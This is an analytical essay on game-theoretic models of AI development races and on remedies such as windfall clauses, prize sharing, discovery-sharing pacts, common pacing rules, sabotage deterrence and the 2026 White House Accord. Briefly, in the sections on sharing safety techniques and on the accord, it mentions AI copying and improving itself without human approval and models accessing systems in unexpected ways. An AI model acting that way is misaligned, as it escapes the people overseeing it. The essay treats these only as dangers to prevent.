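A company has less reason to take risks to win if it would still do well after losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest four ways to bring this about: building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects, and agreeing on common aims. They do not estimate how much any of these would lower enmity (e).

Trust lowers enmity only if a competitor expects its rival to treat it well after winning. Expecting the rival to test its systems carefully is not enough. Common aims are easy to declare, and a company may abandon them later, as OpenAI did with its promise to assist a careful rival that shared its values. More detailed proposals try to give the loser something it can count on in advance.

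### A pledge to give away extreme profits

Under a *windfall clause*, an AI company makes a binding promise to donate much of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a scale that works like income tax:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this range to donate |
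|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would donate about $488 billion a year, or just under a tenth of its profits. The main purpose of the donations was to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality, not to slow a race.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows such a promise because courts judge a decision by what it was expected to cost at the time. They estimate that the expected cost to a company with a 1% chance of earning those profits by 2060 would be $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The argument gets weaker as AI companies succeed, because at a 50% chance the same promise would cost about $32 billion, not counting payments that might start sooner.

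### When the pledge pays for itself

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the original race model, requiring the winner to donate a share τ of the prize. Companies may value the chosen causes less than keeping the money, so the model includes a "donation enmity", g. If g is 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and if g is 1, it is as bad as a catastrophe.

A safe win is now worth 1 − τg instead of 1. A rival's safe win is worth (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − g) instead of 1 − e. The definition of enmity then gives a new value of

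e(1 − τ) / (1 − τg)

In the paper's main example, two companies with an e of 0.5 race with public capabilities and a μ of 2. If g is 0.2, their formulas give these results:

| Share pledged | New enmity | Risk of catastrophe | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 21% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 3% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

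A pledge of 10%, about what the $5 trillion company would give, barely changes the race. A full pledge removes the risk, and both companies gain because the added safety is worth more to them than the money they give up.

Whether a full pledge benefits the companies depends on how much they like the causes. In this example, g must be below about 0.42. If g were 0.5, each company's expected payoff would be 0.5 with a full pledge and 0.58 without one. With five companies instead of two, the race is so dangerous that the limit rises to 0.67. The companies would then gain by funding causes even if they would rather see a rival keep the money. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint.

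If the companies already know who is ahead, a smaller pledge can remove the risk. Let s be the safety level the leader would choose without a clause. The smallest pledge that lets it be completely safe is

(1 − s) / (1 − gs)

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5, so s is 0.4. If g is 0.2, a pledge of 65% is enough. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.70.

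Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that sign early would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. Their formulas support this for close races, but a leader with a comfortable margin could be careful without the clause and would gain little from the money it gave away. In the main example, with a full pledge and a g of 0.2, the leader would rather cancel the clause in 64% of races. Cancelling it would do limited harm in those races, because the leader would still choose a safety level of at least 0.8.

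The winner is more tempted to break the promise after the race, when it no longer needs the clause to keep its rivals from cutting safety. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Doubts about payment have the same effect as a smaller pledge. If the companies think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will honor a full pledge, the risk in the example is 13%, the same as if they had pledged half and fully trusted each other.

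### Paying the loser or penalizing unsafe deployment

A donation helps the loser only to the extent that the loser values the cause. Tan considers having the winner give part of the prize directly to the loser. Each dollar transferred this way narrows the gap between them by two dollars, while a dollar donated to a cause that neither values narrows it by one.

In Tan's model, the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out when a state decides whether to deploy first. Prize sharing works anyway, because it reduces what the state gains by being first. States stop deploying too early once the loser's share reaches

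(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

As before, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, D is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deployment. If π is 0.7, D is 100 and I is 1, the loser must receive about 49% of the prize. If D is 10, the loser must still receive 43%. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to promise the other nearly half the value of AGI.

Tan's other remedy is private liability, which would make a reckless victory more expensive but leave the loser no better off. Before deploying an AGI, a developer would have to pay a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed the AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty would apply even if nothing went wrong, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it.

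Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the cost of a catastrophe to each player, or 200 in the example. The developer would then wait until the AGI was worth about 87 instead of 1.4, and at that value the two players together would no longer expect to lose. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still help. With a deposit of 20, the developer would wait until the AGI was worth 10.

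The formula may overstate the deposit needed. It assumes the developer loses the money only in a catastrophe, which has a 30% chance in the example, but under the rule Tan describes, a developer without a certificate would lose it for certain. In that case, a deposit of 60 would have the same effect as one of 200.

A government could impose this rule on companies, but no authority could impose it on the United States or China. Tan also warns that a developer might willingly give up its deposit for total dominance, and therefore recommends combining liability with prize sharing, which makes dominance less valuable.

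### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader can also compensate a laggard before the race ends. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

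In the model, two states do research that brings useful discoveries, occasional accidents that hurt both, and eventually a breakthrough that decides the race. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing. The leader is sure to finish first, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

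When the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example in *The IAEA Solution*, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning to keep its discoveries to itself. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

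The pact reduces the cost of being behind in the race but not the cost of losing it, and making defeat less costly can prevent this kind of agreement. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing in the same example from 4 per period to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share at any gap.

Paying the laggard in cash can fail for a different reason. While the laggard does no research, the gap widens until the laggard could never catch up, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to threaten to race again. Cash can still work if discoveries come slowly, since the payments would then last a long time.

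The pact can survive even if the leader cannot check whether the laggard is doing secret research. Such research costs money and might cause an accident that reveals it, so in some versions of the model the laggard does better by keeping the pact.

Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first draft, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty does not fully explain this gap, since many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

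The treaty also required less of its members than an AI pact would require of China. The nuclear powers already had the bomb, so no member had to give up a chance to build it first. China would have to give up the chance to build superintelligence first, and Salib's warning that China will not accept permanent second place applies to this pact.

Sharing discoveries can also speed up a laggard that later breaks its promise. Rivals can limit this risk by sharing only what makes both sides safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of techniques that keep an AI from copying and improving itself without human approval, provided sharing them reveals no commercial or military secrets. The United States already gives China data on satellite positions to prevent collisions. Such exchanges reduce a shared danger but do little for the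 loser of a race.

### Merging rival projects

If all the competitors merged, nobody would lose the race. In the original race model, a single team would take every precaution because it would have no rival to beat. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for an international laboratory, including a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).

A merger could also concentrate power. Whoever controlled the merged laboratory might be able to dominate everyone else, because no competing project could check them. The members could therefore compete for control of it, and countries left outside might fear it as much as they would a hostile state. Merging only the American companies would reduce the number of teams, but it could make an American victory look more threatening to China and so increase China's enmity.

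The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. *International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of that period, finds that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence. The plan still failed. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give them up first. A merger of AI projects would raise the same problem if the leader had to hand over its models before it could be sure its rivals had stopped their own work.

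### Offers to share AI's benefits between countries

Countries could share the gains from AI without merging their projects. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI (such as computing power), access to finished systems, and money. They argue that if a leading state credibly promised to share, other states might gain more by accepting than by running a risky race. But they warn that sharing technology could reduce the leader's advantage and tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The leader could also break its promise, or threaten to withdraw the benefits unless the recipient obeyed.

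Sharing profits can remove only the part of enmity that comes from losing money. Suppose a state's e is 0.5, and 0.4 of this comes from fear that the winner would dominate it. Even if the winner shared all the profits, e would still be about 0.4. To lower it further, the leader would have to share power, for example by giving its rival a say in how the leader's most advanced systems are used, or by giving it defenses that would work against the leader. A leader that wants to win because it distrusts its rival's intentions will be reluctant to do either.

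Actual offers have been much more modest. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative includes "shared benefits" among its principles and promises to help poorer countries with AI infrastructure. In 2024, the United States announced a $100 million partnership for training and access to AI in developing countries. Neither offer gives the United States or China a claim on the other's gains. Dennis and colleagues point out that such programs can help each country win allies and customers at the other's expense, which would intensify the rivalry.

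Companies have not done much either. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, an arrangement similar to a windfall clause. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues cited reports that the company planned to drop the cap to attract investors. They found no other company in the AI supply chain required to give away profits above a set level.

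Researchers have mixed views on benefit sharing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as a way to build trust between racing nations, but only as a "soft" commitment, because binding ones are "likely technically infeasible". In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) stress that US-China rivalry strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. *Against racing to AGI* is more hopeful, arguing that cooperation could reduce both the danger from AI and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. Partly for this reason, the paper raises the value of not racing from 3 to 5 in its payoff table, though these numbers are only illustrative.

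*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which brought together scientists from several regions, makes a narrower recommendation. It says that all countries and companies have an interest in sharing "certain safety information", even with competitors. Rivals can accept this more easily than prize sharing because the winner still keeps the whole prize, but for the same reason losing remains almost as bad as before.

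## Making restraint possible between rivals who distrust each other

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might be good for AI to advance slightly more slowly than expected. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, saying, "I would prefer that." Asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis said, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports both exchanges, along with Amodei's warning that a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce.

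*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats the two exchanges as one, which makes it seem that Amodei endorsed a pause. He had agreed only to a slower pace, and in November he called a pause undesirable. But both men said they would rather go slower if their rivals did too. Prize sharing would encourage a slower pace by making defeat less bad. Other measures leave enmity (e) unchanged and change what a competitor can gain by racing.

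### When rivals can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that improve their AI at the same speed until they decide to stop, after which they cannot start again. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. While either continues, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the AI they have built.

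Suppose each company sees immediately when the other stops. At some point, further progress becomes so dangerous that a company would stop if its rival had. A company that reaches this point knows that its rival will see it stop and will then stop too, so it has no reason to continue. Neither company goes past this point in any equilibrium. This holds even if the companies dislike each other, as long as each is sure that the other will act in its own interest.

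This limit can still be very dangerous if being ahead is valuable. In one of the paper's examples, if its unit of time is taken as a year, two companies that split the market evenly whatever happens stop after about one year, having run a 22% risk of disaster. If a one-year lead would instead bring 73% of the market, they can race for three and a half years and run a 78% risk.

### Slow detection and distrust

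When a company stops racing, its rival may take time to notice. Until then, the company loses ground and the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster is one equilibrium, though both companies stopping is another. With faster detection, both always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second, so they go somewhat too far.

In another example, an unending race would lead to disaster after a year on average. If each company is sure that its rival would stop after seeing it stop, racing forever is an equilibrium only when noticing that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years on average. Even poor monitoring would be enough to prevent that equilibrium.

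Distrust does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. If detection takes two years on average, their formulas give three zones of trust:

| Confidence that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Companies willing to stop either do so at once or race until disaster |
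| Above 17% | Companies willing to stop become less likely to race forever as trust rises |

In the middle zone, neither company will stop first, but both will stop at an agreed time. In the top zone, stopping first can be worth the risk. At 50% confidence, the chance that two companies willing to stop would race forever is at most 4%. The thresholds are low because the race in this example is so dangerous that a company loses little by betting on its rival's restraint.

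Some officials have almost no confidence that a rival would match their restraint. In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out an American pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A government that is certain of this has no reason to stop in the hope that its rival will copy it.

Better monitoring can make restraint harder before it makes it easier. A company that has agreed to stop at a certain moment can cheat by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If companies are slow to learn what their rivals have done, this is dangerous because the company keeps racing for a long time. If they learn sooner, waiting is less dangerous, so both companies wait and neither stops. If they learn sooner still, a company can risk stopping first because its rival will soon follow.

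Suppose each company is about 8% confident that the other is willing to stop. With an average detection delay of two and a half years, they can stop together. If the delay falls to one year, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At six months, a company can benefit from stopping first, though with so little trust the companies may still fail to stop. Monitoring cannot fully replace trust. Even with instant detection, every equilibrium in this example ends in disaster if confidence is below about 5%.

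The results depend on the assumption that a company that stops cannot resume. Fudenberg and Koh note that if companies could resume, the threat of doing so might sustain either a longer race or an earlier stop. They also consider AI that remains dangerous after development ends. In that case, a high but constant danger would give a company no reason to stop, because it would face the same danger whether or not it continued.

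### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models companies that can slow down, pause and resume. It assumes that AI is dangerous only when it is ahead of safety research, which advances steadily but more slowly than the companies can advance AI. When the danger is moderate, the companies may either race or hold back. If they hold back, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance exactly as fast as safety research. Each can keep the other to this pace by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up.

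If the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, such an arrangement is possible when the danger is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

Here, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Constant racing remains an equilibrium unless the danger exceeds (1 − g)α. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers both thresholds by four fifths, because companies that slow to the pace of safety research then give up less progress.

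A higher β makes joint restraint easier to sustain, even though a company that loses more from its rival's progress has more reason to want the rival to fail. The companies hurt each other more when both race, so both have more to gain from slowing down together. If g is 0.5 and α is 2, raising β from 1 to 1.5 halves the first threshold, from 0.5 to 0.25. In the original race model, teams choose only once, so they cannot act on this common interest. β does not affect the second threshold, so a higher β makes restraint possible without ruling out a race.

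Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn of a model until its release. If this lag is six months and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, a company that secretly races can gain a three-month lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of danger, restraint fails if the lag is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag.

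For this to work, rivals would have to learn what the evaluators find. METR's report on Anthropic shows the difficulty, since Anthropic redacted information that might help other developers. An evaluator could perhaps avoid this by reporting only whether a company had exceeded an agreed pace.

### What a common rule could achieve

A shared rule limits every competitor at once. Gan calculates what such a rule could achieve in a scenario based on assumptions. The scenario's dangerous period begins when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three companies racing at full speed would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

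Under the common rule that is best for the companies' joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The companies would spend 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable, compared with 50% in the race. Winning in this scenario is worth four times as much as losing safely, and a catastrophe leaves a company with nothing, so e is 0.75. Shrinking the prize until e was 0.5 would lower the risk to 49%, which is far less of a reduction than the common rule achieves with e still at 0.75.

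Gan gives two reasons why companies race faster than the common rule would allow. One is the contest, since a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize. The other is that each company counts only its own third of the losses that its haste imposes on the industry. To see how much each matters, Gan asks how far a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a racing company will accept it. (For small values, the total hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe.) The answer is

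Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the reduction needed is about 8.3%, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

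The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause Gan removes first:

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the higher risk, removing only the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. But if each company first has to count all the harm its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it only to 6%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. The averages are a reasonable compromise, but no single figure is the contest's true share.

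One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three. If only one slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring, mainly because each company creates just a third of the hazard. Even if one company's share disappeared, the other two would create a risk of about 60% at full speed.

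Gan also considers what would happen if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No company could get ahead, so all would slow to a common pace without a rule requiring it. But foreign rivals could read the findings too, and any company that kept some research private would again have a reason to hurry.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that safety research makes AI safer each month. Without it, companies in Gan's model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. A long delay may also be politically impossible. If fear of China limited the delay to 12 months, the best common rule would still leave a 47% risk. But the model's rule counts only the companies' losses, and one that also counted the public's would presumably be stricter.

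### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

No authority can impose a common rule on the United States and China, so some writers would rely on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centers. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of such attacks might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

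Even a modest chance of sabotage could be enough to deter a state from racing. In the earlier example in which each state loses 5 in a catastrophe, a state whose rival pauses gets 5.5 by racing and 5 by pausing, so it races. If the rival had a 10% chance of destroying the project and leaving the state with nothing, racing would be worth only 4.95. The state would then pause, even though it minds losing the race as much as before.

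The threat must also be believable, which depends on enmity. Suppose an attack carried a 10% risk of a nuclear war as bad as an AI catastrophe. A state with an e of 0.3 might run that risk to stop a safe rival, but a state with an e of 0.02 would not. Reducing enmity could therefore weaken this kind of deterrence, unless the state making the threat expected its rival to be reckless.

Critics doubt that the threat would work, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that it is not credible. A false alarm could start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent. Governments would also have reason to hide and scatter their data centers, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. In the Intelligence Rising games, the trailing side quite often attacked the leader, so the danger of sabotage had not kept the leader from racing.

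### How far verification has come

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. The statement had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Fortune (2026) reported that it did not ask any company to slow down yet. The request suggests that the signatories do not think adequate tools exist.

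Gan's common rule would be especially hard to verify. If one company secretly raised the share of its computing power used for research from 0.06% to 0.33%, it would finish in 55 months instead of 69. By Gan's formula, this would raise its chance of winning from 33% to about 59%. To catch it, inspectors would have to notice that the company had diverted about a quarter of 1% of its computing power. A ban on very large training runs would probably be easier to check, because such runs need many chips for a long time.

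Some cooperation requires much less verification. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States can benefit from working with China on safety without trusting China or slowing its own AI development. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Working together on this, like the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, would reduce a shared danger without limiting the race.

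### The White House Accord

The main American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. It calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

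Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Audits could make AI safer by leading companies to do more safety work, but the companies would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If each company used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk in the main scenario would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

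The companies set their first deadlines at a meeting with the administration on December 3, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

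The controls are meant partly to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

Gan's model does not include monitoring, so its conclusion may miss one possible benefit. Auditors who could examine unreleased models might eventually provide the early warning that Fudenberg and Koh consider important for restraint. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so a company could pass every audit without its rivals learning how fast it was progressing. All six companies are also American, so Bessent would learn nothing from their audits about whether China would pause.
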